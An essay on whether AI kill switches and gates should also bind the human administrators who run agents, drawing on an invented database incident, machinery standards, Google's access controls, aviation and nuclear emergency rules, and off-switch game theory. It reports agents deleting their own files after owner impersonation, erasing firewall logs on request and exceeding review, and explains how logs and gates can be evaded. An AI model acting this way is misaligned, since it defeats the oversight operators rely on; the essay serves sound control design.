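# Whether a kill switch should bind the people who run an AI system

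## What a kill switch stops and what binding the operator means

A kill switch is a control that stops a machine or a program at once and keeps it stopped. Factories and escalators have them, and companies that let AI systems act on their behalf increasingly want them too. Hall's *What even is an AI kill switch?* reports that a bill before the US Congress would require developers of advanced AI to keep the means to shut their systems down. Most of the discussion concerns stopping the AI, but the person who runs it can usually type commands that reach the same databases and accounts. Whether the switch should also stop that person is a separate question, and discussing it requires defining some terms.

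### From a command to its effect

An AI agent is an AI model connected to software that lets it act. The model, usually a large language model like those behind chatbots, reads a goal and works out the next step. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written by six cyber security agencies from five countries, describes agents as pursuing loosely specified goals through long plans, without continuous human intervention.

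A model can act only through the program around it, which Homeland Security News Wire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* calls a harness. The harness connects the model to files, accounts and tools, and controls which actions the agent can take. In *The Law of Stop* (2026), the law professor Oren Perez gives the example of a model asked to send an email. The model only produces a request, and the email leaves only when the program that holds the account executes that request. A halt can therefore work at the program, because revoking a password or cutting a connection stops it whatever the model writes.

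An *operator* here means a person with administrative rights over the running system, someone who can start and stop agents, change their permissions and log in to the machines they work on. (The Australian Signals Directorate uses the word for the organisation that runs the agents.)

A *gate* is a check that an action must pass before it takes effect. The six agencies recommend a central decision point that verifies identity and permission for every request, because permissions become outdated. In one of their scenarios, an intruder takes over a scheduling component, and the agent keeps relying on approvals it stored at start-up. For actions where a mistake would be serious, such as deleting critical records, they want a human to approve first.

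A *halt*, or kill switch, stops a system's actions until someone lifts it. Lifting a halt lets the system act again, but restarting the work is a separate step. An *override* is an action that goes ahead despite a gate or halt that would otherwise have stopped it. A gate can be a soft block, which is a warning that the person facing it can dismiss, or a hard block, which that person can't dismiss. An *audit log* records who did what and when, so that others can check it later.

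When an agent issues a command, the model writes a request and the harness passes it to the gate, which allows or refuses it. If the gate allows the request, the database or mail server carries it out. The log records the request and the answer. A halt blocks this path at some point, and an override bypasses the halt or the gate.

Operators can often act without going through the model or the harness. An administrator with a database password can log in and delete a record without passing through a gate inside the harness. If the company puts the same gate in front of the database instead, both the administrator's commands and the model's must pass through it. A rule that everyone must pass the same checks has little force while one group can bypass them.

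### Four questions in one phrase

"Kill switch" sounds like one thing, but anyone who builds one has to settle four matters that have little to do with each other.

Anyone standing near an escalator may stop it, but it is less clear who may halt agents inside a company's software. IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated* raises the choice between the vendor and the customer's chief information officer. A halt can also be the default. Gulf News describes a rule at OpenAI under which the most severe alerts should lead to a pause unless staff establish within 30 minutes of being paged that the alert is false. The system also has to recognise whoever holds the power to halt it. Perez recounts a case in which an agent shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrative privileges because a stranger had changed his display name to match the owner's.

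A kill switch can stop the operator's actions as well as the AI's, depending on what it shuts off. Michael Vermeer of the RAND Corporation told Hall that if a company controls the servers, cutting their power or network connection may be enough. That also stops any command the operator sends to those servers. Cybernews' *CrowdStrike says it's now able to shut down rogue AI agents* describes a narrower product from the security company CrowdStrike, which terminates a misbehaving agent, blocks it from launching again and cuts off its network access. These measures apply only to the agent, so the person using them keeps their own access.

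**Who may lift it?** People seem to forget this question most easily. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre wants companies to settle in advance who owns an agent, approves its access, monitors it, reviews incidents and can stop it. The list, as reported in Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*, does not include who may let the agent act again. Gulf News does include approval of a restart among the decisions to make beforehand. Perez found a gap in law too, as none of the forty AI governance instruments surveyed gives a complete account of when operation may resume.

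The same British agency recommends measures that tie each action to a particular system or user, according to CIR Magazine's *NCSC*. This gets harder when a person acts through an agent. In a scenario from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners, an attacker approves payments under the identity of a trusted procurement agent, and the logs look legitimate. A milder version of the problem occurs when an honest operator tells an agent to delete a record and the log names only the agent.

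Perez divides the subject differently, into what can technically be stopped, who may stop it, what evidence justifies a stop and whose knowledge counts. These only partly overlap with the four questions above, and he is mainly concerned with how authority is divided among developers, deployers and public bodies, rather than with the administrator operating the system. But his general point that a switch is a device and somebody still has to write the rules for its use applies to both.

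### Four ways to bind an operator

A company can bind its operators in at least four ways:

- (a) The operator's own commands pass the same checks as an agent's.
- (b) A halt stops the operator's commands too.
- (c) The operator cannot lift a halt alone.
- (d) The operator can neither act unlogged nor edit the log.

None of these implies the others. A company that trusts its administrators might adopt only (d), letting them do anything and reading the log afterwards. Another might adopt (c) without (b), so that an administrator can work by hand on a halted system but needs a colleague's agreement before the agents may act again. (Security engineers call a rule that requires two or more people to approve an action *multi-party authorization*.) Adopting (b) without (c) constrains an operator only weakly, because the operator can lift the halt with one command. But the operator has to do so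 deliberately, and if (d) is also in place, other people can see that it happened.

The fourth binding, (d), is easy to get wrong. The six agencies describe an insider who misuses legitimate access by asking an agent to install a security patch and also "clean up the firewall logs". The agent does both because it has broad write access. An operator who cannot edit the log directly could likewise change it through an agent that can. The agencies' remedy is to deny agents write access to logs and hold any request to delete log entries until a human has reviewed it. For (d) to hold, that human has to be someone other than the operator who made the request.

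### A halt at 02:10

In this invented case, a retailer has three administrators running 40 agents that merge duplicate entries and correct addresses in its customer database. The gate blocks any single command that changes more than 500 records. One night the agents begin to treat customers who share a surname and a postcode as duplicates. Each agent deletes a few dozen records at a time, well under the limit, and together they delete 1,800 before a monitor detects the problem. The halt fires at 02:10. The administrator on duty, whose two colleagues are asleep, writes a repair script that copies the missing records back from the midnight backup. She wants to run it before customers try to log in that morning.

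If none of the four bindings applies, the halt stops the agents and she runs the script. If the script has a mistake of its own, nothing prevents that mistake from affecting the database.

Under (a), the script must pass through the gate, which blocks it because it would change 1,800 records in one command. The bad deletions got past the same limit because they were made in small pieces. She can split the script into four batches of 450, which will pass, since under (a) alone the halt does not apply to her commands. Whether this is a sensible workaround or an evasion of the rule depends on what the limit was for.

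Under (b) the size of the batches makes no difference, because the database accepts no changes from anyone during the halt. She can still read the records, compare them with the backup and test her script on a copy. If she is allowed to lift the halt herself, she can then run the repair, and the outcome depends largely on what lifting the halt does to the 40 agents.

If only (c) is in force, the script runs immediately. The halt binds the agents but not her, though she cannot let them act again without a colleague. If (b) is also in force, the repair has to wait until somebody answers the phone, which might take ten minutes or until morning.

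Under (d), nothing delays her as long as the log is working. The script runs, and a machine she does not administer logs her name, the time and the command. If that machine is down, the command has to fail, or she would be acting unlogged. This resembles a gate that *fails closed*, meaning it refuses all actions when it is broken or unreachable.

Under all four, other systems may still act on instructions the agents have already sent. Suppose that at 02:09 the agents had sent the mailing system a list of closed accounts. The mailing system would keep sending goodbye letters to people who never left. Gulf News gives the example of a payment, which stopping the agent may not cancel if another system has already received the instruction. Someone has to find these instructions and deal with each one separately.

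### Why resetting a stop must not restart the machine

The emergency-stop standard ISO 13850, *Safety of machinery* (2015), requires that a single human action trigger the stop and that the stop hold until someone resets it by hand. Until then, no start command may have any effect on the operations that it stopped. The reset must be intentional, and it must not itself start the machine.

Resetting the button and starting the machine are separate steps because they require different judgements. IDEC's *Intended resetting*, a page from a maker of industrial switches, includes a clause of the standard that requires the machine's instructions to call for an inspection before anyone releases the button, to find out why someone pressed it. Whoever resets the button is therefore stating that the cause has gone. Starting the machine requires a further judgement that it can move safely, with everybody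 clear of it. The person at the button may be able to make the first judgement but not the second because, as Pilz's *When the emergency stop is operated on a machine* points out, part of the machine may be out of sight from there. If the reset also restarted the machine, a person who released the button too early, or by accident, would set it moving with the fault still present and possibly with a colleague inside.

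The same separation would help at 02:10. If lifting the halt leaves the agents idle until someone gives a separate start command, the administrator can lift it, run her repair and check the result. If lifting the halt also restarts them, she has to repair the database while 40 faulty agents keep deleting from it.

The factory stop also shows that a real design can include some of the bindings without the others. It has (b), because no start command works during the stop, whoever gives it, and ISO expressly includes emergencies arising from "the behaviour of persons". It lacks (c), because one person can reset it. IDEC describes a way to add (c) when several people enter a danger zone. Each worker hangs a personal padlock on the pressed switch and keeps the key, so nobody can reset it while a colleague's lock is on. The company notes that the standard does not require such protection against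 unintended resets. As for (d), an ordinary button keeps no record of who pressed it, and Perez observes that when everyone present may press an escalator's stop button, it may be impossible to trace responsibility afterwards.

The comparison is limited because a stopped press usually does no further harm, whereas deleted customer records stay deleted, and the damage may keep growing while the halt prevents their repair. The standard addresses a similar problem by exempting machines whose risk an emergency stop would not reduce, and by forbidding the stop from impairing other protective functions, such as freeing trapped people or putting out fires. By analogy, a halt that binds the operator of a database should at least leave backups running and records readable. Whether it should also allow a repair script to run is much more contentious.

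### Three positions

Few authors ask directly whether a halt should bind the operator, so each of these positions draws on several of them.

An operator's commands should pass the same checks as an agent's, and a halt should stop both, regardless of the operator's rank or good intentions.

*The last word to the operator* is the view that gates and halts exist to restrain the agents, and that the person responsible for the system should be able to override either without anyone else's approval.

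The operator may override a gate or a halt only if someone else approves and the action is recorded in a log that neither of them can alter.

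## The case for holding everyone to the same gate

The case for a gate that can stop administrators rests mostly on how computers receive commands and on what a company can find out after an incident. Such a gate can look like an insult, because companies give administrators wide powers out of trust, but the case for it doesn't depend on suspicion. Engineers at Google have made much of this case in writing, and the rest comes from older security research and reports of recent failures.

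### The same command does the same damage

A database carries out any valid deletion command, whatever the sender intended. *Zero Touch Prod* (Czapiński and Wolafka, 2019), a talk by two Google engineers, gives the example of a colleague who wants to shut down a service for maintenance on a group of machines that no longer has any users. The colleague mistypes the group's name, pastes the wrong command, or types into the wrong window, and shuts down machines that people are using. The next example is an engineer who disrupts a service on purpose. Users see much the same outage in both cases.

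*Design for Least Privilege*, a chapter of Google's book *Building Secure and Reliable Systems* (Barrett, Joyner and colleagues, 2020), asks readers to imagine the worst they could do to their employer, first deliberately and then by mistake. It concludes that a company should limit the privileges even of people it generally trusts, because trusted people mistype commands and fall for phishing emails. A Citigroup trader's erroneous order in 2022 showed that such mistakes are not limited to software engineers.

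In the 02:10 example, the administrator's repair script might match customers by surname and postcode, the same mistake the agents made. It could then damage 1,800 records with a single command, as many as the agents damaged with dozens of small ones. A gate that checked only the agents would let the script through.

A command is equally dangerous whether a person or an agent issues it, but people and agents may not issue dangerous commands equally often. If experienced administrators rarely issue them, a gate in front of those administrators will mostly interrupt good work.

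### An exemption belongs to an account

A gate grants whatever permissions the company has attached to a password, login token or user name, but it can't identify the person using them. Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), still a standard reference on computer security, call the entity that holds permissions a "principal", and note that several people may share one. An exemption for a trusted administrator therefore also covers anyone who obtains her password or uses her unlocked laptop.

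Perez's example of an agent that obeyed a stranger comes from *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026). Twenty AI researchers spent two weeks trying to mislead a handful of agents, each with its own virtual machine, an email account and access to the chat service Discord. Each agent had an owner, the person with administrative control over it. One agent, Ash, refused repeated requests for information about other users from a researcher who was not its owner. The researcher then changed their Discord display name to "Chris", the owner's name. This failed in the same channel, because Ash checked the account's permanent ID number. In a new private channel, where Ash had no access to the earlier conversation, it accepted the name and carried out the shutdown, deletions and handover that Perez describes. The deleted files held Ash's memory and tool settings.

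Another of their cases indicates how much an owner's identity can matter. A researcher had pressed the same agent for over an hour to leave the chat server, and it had repeatedly agreed to go. One message from the real owner immediately reversed that agreement.

Shapira and colleagues were looking for weaknesses, so the case shows that this one exists but not how common it is. The agent also judged identity by display name, which a conventional login system would not do. They suggest giving the agent the owner's permanent ID, although this works only within Discord. Stronger authentication makes it harder to impersonate someone who is exempt, but an impostor who succeeds still gets the full exemption. If a gate outside the agent had blocked the deletion of those files no matter who asked, impersonating the owner would have been much less useful.

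### Agents borrow their operators' permissions

A company that exempts its staff from a control may also exempt the AI agents that share their permissions. In December 2025, an Amazon cloud service that shows customers their spending was down for 13 hours. *Agent Safety Should Be a Runtime Contract* (Ng, Han and colleagues, 2026) cites reports that engineers had allowed Kiro, Amazon's AI coding tool, to try to delete and recreate the service's environment. According to The Decoder's summary, the Financial Times reported that Amazon treated such tools as an extension of the operator and gave them the same permissions. The engineers involved did not need the second person's approval that Amazon normally required.

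Amazon disputes this account. It attributes the outage to a misconfigured role and says any developer tool, or a person working by hand, could have caused the same problem. A spokesperson told The Stack that the engineer's role had broader permissions than expected and that Kiro asks for authorization by default before it acts.

Who should face the gate depends little on which version is right. If the Financial Times is correct, an agent inherited an engineer's freedom from review, and if Amazon is correct, the engineer could have caused the outage without an agent. Either way, checking every command that arrived under that role might have prevented the outage. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for access to production, the live systems that customers use. The Stack points out that Amazon did not specify who counts as a peer or whether the rule covers access by agents.

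Giving every agent its own account would help a gate distinguish agents from people, as long as nobody lets an agent work through a person's login. Even then, it can still be unclear whose command is being run. If the administrator at 02:10 asks an AI assistant to write her repair script and runs it under her own name, the command could be considered hers or the assistant's. Applying the same rules to both makes it unnecessary to settle that question.

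### Who deleted the other 300 records?

Suppose the retailer's staff find 2,100 records missing in the morning, but the log accounts for only the agents' 1,800. If the log doesn't include administrators' commands, a careless colleague, somebody with a stolen password, or an agent using an administrator's login might have removed the other 300. All three administrators are under suspicion, and none can prove their innocence.

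Barrett and colleagues describe an audit as a way to detect malicious operators, stolen credentials and misbehaving software. An auditor can't tell these apart using a log that has gaps for administrators. Recording that an administrator logged in isn't enough either, because it shows little about what she did next. Many tools record typed commands, but a knowledgeable insider can easily evade many of them. Barrett and colleagues recommend replacing open-ended access with small administrative functions, each of which leaves a specific entry in the log.

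This argument supports a weaker conclusion than the others. It requires only that administrators' commands be logged, and a company could log them without ever blocking any.

### Three principles from 1975

Saltzer and Schroeder wrote about computers that many people used at once, and one of their concerns was that a legitimate user could be the intruder. Three of their eight design principles apply directly to the operator.

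*Complete mediation* requires the system to check every access to every object for authority. The principle covers recovery, shutdown and maintenance as well as normal operation. The 02:10 repair is a recovery, so the principle applies to the script as much as to the agents' routine work. It also requires a reliable way to identify the source of each request, and scepticism about reusing the results of earlier checks. If the gate approved an agent's deletions at 02:00, that approval should not remain valid after the halt.

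Ng and colleagues adapt complete mediation to AI agents by requiring every interaction between the model and the world to pass through the harness. That version would not cover an administrator who logs in to the database directly, but the original principle would.

Under *least privilege*, every program and every user has only the privileges the job requires. The retailer's agents have to merge duplicate entries, which they could do by marking records as merged, without any power to delete them permanently. The administrator on night duty has to restore records but probably never has to erase the whole customer table. The same gate can therefore apply to all callers and give them different permissions, as long as every caller has limits.

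*Separation of privilege* is the principle that a lock needing two keys is safer than a lock needing one, because different people can hold the keys and "no single accident, deception, or breach of trust" is then enough to open it. At the retailer, two administrators might have to agree before the database accepts a change to more than 500 records, whether an agent or a person proposes it. Saltzer and Schroeder recommend this "where feasible", and it may not be feasible at ten past two, when both colleagues are asleep. The principle also supports letting an operator override a gate with a second person's approval, so it doesn't specifically favour holding everyone to the same gate.

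"The Protection of Information in Computer Systems" describes its design principles as warnings rather than absolute rules. A design that breaks one deserves careful review but may still be acceptable. By that standard, an exemption for administrators isn't automatically a mistake, but whoever grants it should be able to explain why the danger is small or how they have dealt with it.

### How such a gate works

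The gate has to be on the only path to the database. Google does this with programs it calls safe proxies, which receive administrative commands and pass on the permitted ones. Engineers configure each target system to accept calls only from its proxy, so a command sent directly gets no response, no matter how senior the sender is. The same proxy can serve people and automated programs.

The gate first identifies the account that sent a command, then checks whether a halt is in force. *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* (2026) describes a system that checks the kill switch on every request, so a stop takes effect at the agent's next action instead of when its credentials expire. This check delays every request, so it has to be quick, and according to the paper, operators hesitate to use a slow kill switch.

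The gate then applies the same rules to human and AI callers, based on the action and the account's permissions. The retailer's limit of 500 records per command is one such rule, but a poor one, because callers can get around it with smaller commands. A better rule would limit the total number of records that all callers can delete in an hour. A limit of 500 would have stopped the agents before they deleted the remaining 1,300 records. It would not have affected her script, which restores records.

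If the gate breaks, it should fail closed. Saltzer and Schroeder give a practical reason for refusing by default. A mistake in a list of permitted actions usually causes a refusal, and somebody soon complains, whereas a mistake in a list of forbidden actions usually lets something through, which people may not notice. But a gate that fails closed also shuts out the people who could repair the database. Google counts this single point of failure among the drawbacks of its proxies and reduces the risk by running several copies. It also lists maintenance, errors in the access rules, and the possibility of an attacker taking over the central machine.

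Before passing a permitted command on, the gate writes it to the log. An administrator with access to the log's storage might still alter an entry later, so each entry includes a *hash*, a short fingerprint that a computer calculates from the entry's contents. In the scheme that Ng and colleagues define, the calculation for each entry also includes the previous entry's hash:

*h*ᵢ = *H*(*e*ᵢ, *h*ᵢ₋₁)

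Here *e*ᵢ is the event, *h*ᵢ its hash and *H* the method of calculation. A change to one event therefore invalidates every later hash.

A toy version, simple enough to check by hand, multiplies the previous fingerprint by 7, adds the number of records affected, and keeps the last three digits, starting from a fingerprint of zero. Suppose one of the retailer's administrators deletes 310 records at 00:40 and later changes the log entry to 10 to hide 300 of the deletions.

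| Entry | Original event | Original fingerprint | Recalculated after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 00:38, agent 17 corrects 45 records | 045 | 045 |
| 2 | 00:40, administrator deletes 310 records | 625 | 325 |
| 3 | 00:43, agent 22 corrects 38 records | 413 | 313 |

Recalculating the second entry's fingerprint gives 325, but the log still shows 625. If the person who altered the entry replaces 625 with 325, the third entry no longer matches, because its stored fingerprint of 413 depended on 625. He can replace that one too, and the altered log will then be consistent. The edit can then be detected only if someone outside his control has kept the original 413. A copy of the last fingerprint is enough to reveal that something has changed, but finding out what changed requires a copy of the entries.

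A real hash covers the whole entry, including the name and the time, and makes it practically impossible to find a different entry with the same fingerprint. The outside copy is still necessary because, as Saltzer and Schroeder observed, a clever attacker can undo the traces of tampering stored inside a computer. Hash chains also can't reveal a command that never reached the log, which is another reason to have no path around the gate.

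### Zero Touch Production

Google has gone further than most companies in keeping its own engineers away from live systems. Under a project called Zero Touch Prod, every change must be made by automation, validated in advance by software, or made through an audited emergency route (break-glass access). For example, an engineer who wants to stop a running job sends the command to a proxy, which records it and checks whether she belongs to the right group. If the command is sensitive, the proxy also waits for approval from a second group. It then runs the command and returns the result.

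In the 2020 book, Google estimated that this approach could have prevented or reduced the effects of about 13% of the outages it had evaluated. In *How Google SREs Modify Production Resources Securely & Safely*, Beekley and Bird (2022) describe their own team of Google engineers, where everyone must take a further step to get access to production. After the team began enforcing this policy, the number of manual changes made with a colleague's approval fell by half compared with the previous year. Beekley and Bird did not report whether outages also fell.

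By June 2024 the policy had become stricter for the most critical services. Google Cloud's *How Google protects its production services* (2024) describes controls called No Persons, under which nobody may access those services alone, even in an emergency. Engineers request a privileged role temporarily, usually for less than a day, and a colleague must approve the request. The one exception is a lockout, when normal access has failed. For lockouts, Google keeps special keys offline in tamper-resistant hardware and records the complete session.

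These policies are good evidence that a very large company can operate with rules that bind its trusted engineers. They are weaker evidence for applying identical rules to people and automation, because Google often requires more of people, since its automated programs have usually passed a human check already. According to Google Cloud, a change to code or configuration enters production only after someone other than its author approves it. When an AI agent chooses its next step while running, no one has done a comparable review of that step. If anything, Google's reasoning would support raising the checks on agents to the level it sets for people.

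### Can a company rely on accountability afterwards?

A company can fire or sue an administrator who misuses her access, and knowing this gives her reason to be careful. An agent has no job to lose, so it might seem sensible to block agents beforehand and judge people afterward by what the log shows.

Stanford Law School's *Kill Switches Don’t Work If the Agent Writes the Policy* distinguishes between reviewing what an agent has done and controlling what it may do next. The same distinction applies to operators. Review can deter deliberate misuse, but an engineer who types into the wrong window isn't weighing the consequences, and disciplining him doesn't restore the service. Review also depends on identifying the right person, which is difficult when someone else used the operator's account.

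Still, the objection has some force where mistakes are easy to undo. Saltzer and Schroeder discuss relying on a reliable record of a breach instead of stronger protection. Their example is a military plan that its owners can replace once they know an enemy has seen it, but they doubt that anyone could guarantee discovering the breach. Barrett and colleagues recommend setting controls according to the damage an action could do, and treat a function that deletes data differently from one that reads it. A gate could likewise let small, reversible changes through, whoever makes them, and hold back irreversible ones. This would answer much of the objection without exempting anyone.

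### Speed and scale

Forty agents can issue more commands in a minute than an administrator types in a night. According to an opinion article in TechInformed, there is almost no time for a human to intervene once an agent has begun a task. The same rules might therefore be too loose for the agents or too strict for the administrator.

One reason to hold everyone to the same gate is that it can measure speed and scale directly. A person typing by hand will seldom reach a limit of 500 deletions an hour. Someone who does reach it is usually running a script, which is as fast as an agent.

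Human approval is harder to apply equally. An administrator who makes five changes a night can ask a colleague to approve each one, but nobody could review every request from 40 agents. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) makes this point about scale and adds that a series of steps that look harmless can together break a rule, as the retailer's small deletions did. It recommends that an automatic policy check the whole series and refer only selected cases to a human. The policy could refer a person's commands for approval in the same way, although agents would presumably trigger it far more often.

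Rules about the action can even allow the repair at 02:10. The gate might accept any change that restores records exactly as they stood in the midnight backup, regardless of how many records are involved or who sends it. The company could keep this kind of change available during a halt, much as the emergency-stop standard keeps fire-fighting equipment working. The administrator could then make her repair without an exemption. But somebody has to think of such a rule in advance, so it would not help her with a fault that nobody had foreseen.

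## The case for leaving the operator the last word

The main reason to let the operator overrule a gate or a halt is that a fault may appear that no rule anticipated. Someone then has to decide whether the rules still serve their purpose, and the operator on duty may be the only person available who can. The other two reasons are that she has to answer for the outcome and that a safety system nobody can overrule is itself a machine outside human control. The case draws on aviation and nuclear law, game theory and a recent framework for AI systems, none of which deals directly with an administrator's own commands.

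### When a rule forbids the right action

During the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, a partial meltdown at a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, the operators needed to close off the plant's accumulators, tanks that use pressurised nitrogen to push water into the reactor. They needed to do this while the reactor was still under substantial pressure, to keep nitrogen out of the core. According to Denton (1982), in *Publication of Proposed Rule on Applicability of License Conditions and Technical Specifications*, nobody had foreseen this during licensing, and the technical specifications (the detailed operating limits attached to the licence) did not allow it.

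Harold Denton directed reactor regulation at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), whose rules at the time never allowed departures from a licence. His notice lists other ways for a sound rule to fail. Several pieces of equipment may break at once, or an accident may take a different course from the one the procedure was written for. A routine test that falls due during an emergency could also distract the crew or put equipment they need out of use.

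Rules in software can fail in the same way. A gate that allows any change restoring records from the midnight backup would allow the repair at 02:10. But if the agents had begun deleting records at 23:30, the midnight backup would be missing some customers. The administrator would need to restore from the 18:00 copy, and the gate would block that change.

The argument from responsibility was also made about nuclear plants. A review group within the NRC had recommended that a plant get the agreement of the most senior NRC staff available before departing from its licence. The Commission declined, partly because requiring agreement would tend to shift the burden of safety from the plant to the regulator, and perhaps to NRC staff on site who were unqualified to judge. By the same reasoning, a retailer that holds its administrator responsible for the database should not leave the final decision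 to a gate. This only partly supports giving the operator the last word, because the retailer could instead hold the gate's designers responsible for whatever it blocks.

An operator who can't overrule a faulty gate in time is in much the same position as one facing a faulty agent. The worry about machines outside human control is easy to exaggerate, since people write gates and can rewrite them, but rewriting one may take longer than an emergency allows. In 2014 the crew of a Lufthansa airliner had to switch off part of its air-data system to stop an automatic protection from pushing the nose down.

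### The pilot's authority

eCFR's *§ 91.3 Responsibility and authority of the pilot in command*, from the US government's online edition of federal regulations, has three short paragraphs. Lawyers cite it as 14 CFR 91.3. Paragraph (a) makes the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft's operation and the final authority over it. Under paragraph (b), a pilot facing an in-flight emergency that requires immediate action may deviate from any rule of Part 91, the general operating and flight rules, but only "to the extent required to meet that emergency". Paragraph (c) obliges the pilot to send a written report of the deviation if the head of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) asks for one.

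In an emergency, a pilot can depart from an air traffic control clearance without anyone's approval, but must return to normal procedure quickly. FAA's *Emergency Procedures* (2015) requires the pilot to notify controllers as soon as possible and obtain an amended clearance.

eCFR's *§ 107.21 In-flight emergency* gives the same power, with the same report on request, to people who fly drones from the ground. Pilots therefore don't need to be in physical danger themselves to have this power, which makes the comparison with an administrator at a keyboard somewhat better.

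The comparison is imperfect because the aviation rule gives a pilot legal permission to break other rules but does not require the aircraft to respond to the pilot's commands. An administrator facing a hard block needs an override as well as permission, and the company has to build it.

### Departing from a reactor's licence

The NRC's rule took effect as two paragraphs of its licence conditions, 10 CFR 50.54(x) and (y), and sets narrower terms than the pilot's. As eCFR gives paragraph (x), the company that holds the licence may take reasonable action that departs from a licence condition or technical specification if all of these conditions hold:

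- There is an emergency.
- Protecting public health and safety requires the action immediately.
- No action within the licence that would give adequate or equivalent protection is immediately apparent.

Paragraph (y) requires approval, before anyone takes the action, from at least a licensed senior operator. (At a plant that has certified its permanent shutdown, a certified fuel handler may approve instead.)

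This rule lets one sufficiently senior person decide, without requiring a second person to agree. The 1982 proposal would have required a licensed operator to obtain a senior operator's agreement. Commissioner Gilinsky wanted the senior operator to make the decision, because he understood that ordinary reactor operators were not trained or tested on why the technical specifications mattered. NRC's *When Licensees Depart From a License Condition or Technical Specification* (2008) explains that a senior operator is the lowest-ranking person who may decide. If someone higher in the company is available, the decision passes to that person, who needs neither an operator's licence nor the senior operator's agreement. A plant may still choose to require both to agree.

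Either a senior operator acting alone or a manager with less technical training can therefore have the last word. Giving it to the manager is hard to reconcile with Gilinsky's reason for wanting a senior operator.

The rule in eCFR also requires the plant to notify the NRC of any departure from its technical specifications under this rule as soon as practical, and within an hour at most, unless it has already reported the event as a declared emergency. According to Denton's notice, the NRC would review each use carefully and might sometimes disagree with the plant's judgement, but it would penalise the plant only if the action was unreasonable in the circumstances. eCFR's *§ 53.740 Facility licensee requirements* shows that the NRC has since carried the emergency power, the prior approval and the one-hour report over to a new set of reactor rules, published in March 2026.

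Both laws leave the decision with someone on the spot and allow others to examine it later. They are a better argument for letting a software operator override a gate than for letting her do so unlogged. They also give this authority to people who had to pass examinations to hold their positions, whereas many companies grant administrative rights without any comparable test.

### The off-switch game

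*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gives a formal argument that, under some conditions, a machine whose goal is to benefit a person would leave her able to switch it off. The argument depends on the machine being unsure what is good for her.

Suppose one of the retailer's agents has to decide whether to merge a batch of customer records. The merge has a value *U* of +10 if the records are duplicates and −20 if they belong to different people. The agent assigns a probability of 0.6 to their being duplicates. It can merge the records at once, switch itself off, or propose the merge and wait for a human who knows *U* to either allow it or switch the agent off. In the simplest version, the human is perfectly rational, so she allows the merge if the records are duplicates and switches the agent off if they aren't.

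| The agent's choice | Expected value in general | In this example |
|---|---|---|
| Merge at once | E[*U*] | 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−20) = −2 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |
| Wait for the human | E[max(*U*, 0)] | 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6 |

E[…] means the average over what the agent thinks possible. If the human is rational, waiting is never worse than the other two choices, because she replaces a bad outcome with zero and keeps a good one. It is strictly better whenever the agent thinks that *U* could be either positive or negative. Her decision gives the agent information about *U*. A switch triggered at random, for example by lightning, would give it none, and the agent would have no reason to preserve the switch.

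The benefit disappears if the agent is certain. An agent sure that the records are duplicates expects 10 from merging at once and 10 from waiting, and if the human might make a mistake, it expects less from waiting. Designers can't solve this by making the agent doubt everything. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that an agent with more doubt than the evidence warrants becomes less useful. The loss is greater when the agent has more actions to choose from.

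### What if the human makes mistakes?

Operators are not perfectly rational. Suppose she makes the wrong choice with probability *e*, whether the merge is good or bad. She then allows a good merge with probability 1 − *e* and a bad one with probability *e*, so waiting is worth

0.6 × 10 × (1 − *e*) + 0.4 × (−20) × *e* = 6 − 14*e*.

At an error rate of 10% this is 4.6, still far better than switching off. It falls to zero at *e* = 3/7, or about 43%. Waiting for the operator is therefore better than switching off if the operator is right more than four times out of seven, and even a tired administrator at ten past two seems likely to meet that standard.

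The threshold depends heavily on the stakes. If the harm from merging the wrong records were 1,000 instead of 20, waiting would be worth 6 − 406*e*, and an error rate above about 1.5% would make switching off the better choice. An operator may therefore be good enough to decide about merging addresses but not about deleting the customer table.

A fixed error rate is a simplification. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues analyse a version in which the human errs mostly when little is at stake, and allows an action with probability 1/(1 + exp(−*U*/β)), where a larger β means a less reliable human. With β at 10, she would wrongly refuse the good merge 27% of the time but allow the bad one only 12%, and waiting would be worth about 3.4. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the result to any pattern of beliefs and human errors, on the grounds that the original assumptions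 are typically unrealistic. Some people are the wrong ones to ask. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that is taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool and should not offer the child an off switch.

A more serious limitation than operators' mistakes is that the game contains only one human, and *U* is by definition the value to her. If someone with a stolen password takes her place, the decision-maker's interests no longer match the retailer's. An intruder who allowed every harmful merge and refused every good one would have the same effect as an error rate of 100%, and waiting would be worth −8 to the retailer, compared with −2 for letting the agent act unchecked. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues leave the effect of adding a second human to future work.

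The arithmetic also works if the roles are reversed. Suppose the administrator proposes a repair script that has a 60% chance of gaining 10 and a 40% chance of losing 20, and a gate checks it. If the gate can tell good scripts from bad ones with an error rate below 3/7, the same calculation gives a better expected result when she has to wait for the gate. So the game supports giving the last word to whoever knows most about the consequences. That is often the operator, who can read the error messages and ask why a limit exists, but the argument supports her only in cases where she does know most.

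### Should a machine follow a bad order?

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) examines a closer parallel to a gate that refuses an administrator's command. In its model, a human repeatedly orders a robot to take one of several actions. She knows what she wants, but sometimes orders the wrong thing. One robot always obeys. Another estimates what she wants from her past orders and does whatever seems best by that estimate, even if it contradicts her latest order.

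If the second robot models the human correctly and uses all the evidence properly, it never does worse on average than the obedient one, and it eventually does better unless the human is perfectly rational. As it learns, it obeys less, until it follows orders only when they are the best option available. This is a problem for giving the operator the last word, because a machine that understands her aims well enough should sometimes refuse her.

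The result changes when the robot has a wrong model of what the human cares about. Milli and colleagues simulated robots choosing among ten actions, each described by features that the human might care about. A robot that lacked some of the relevant features disobeyed more than it should have, and could do worse than a robot that always obeyed. Adding irrelevant features did much less harm. It made the robot more obedient, but the robot still outperformed one that always obeyed. Milli and colleagues recommend robots that err on the side of obedience at first and eventually decide for themselves when to follow orders.

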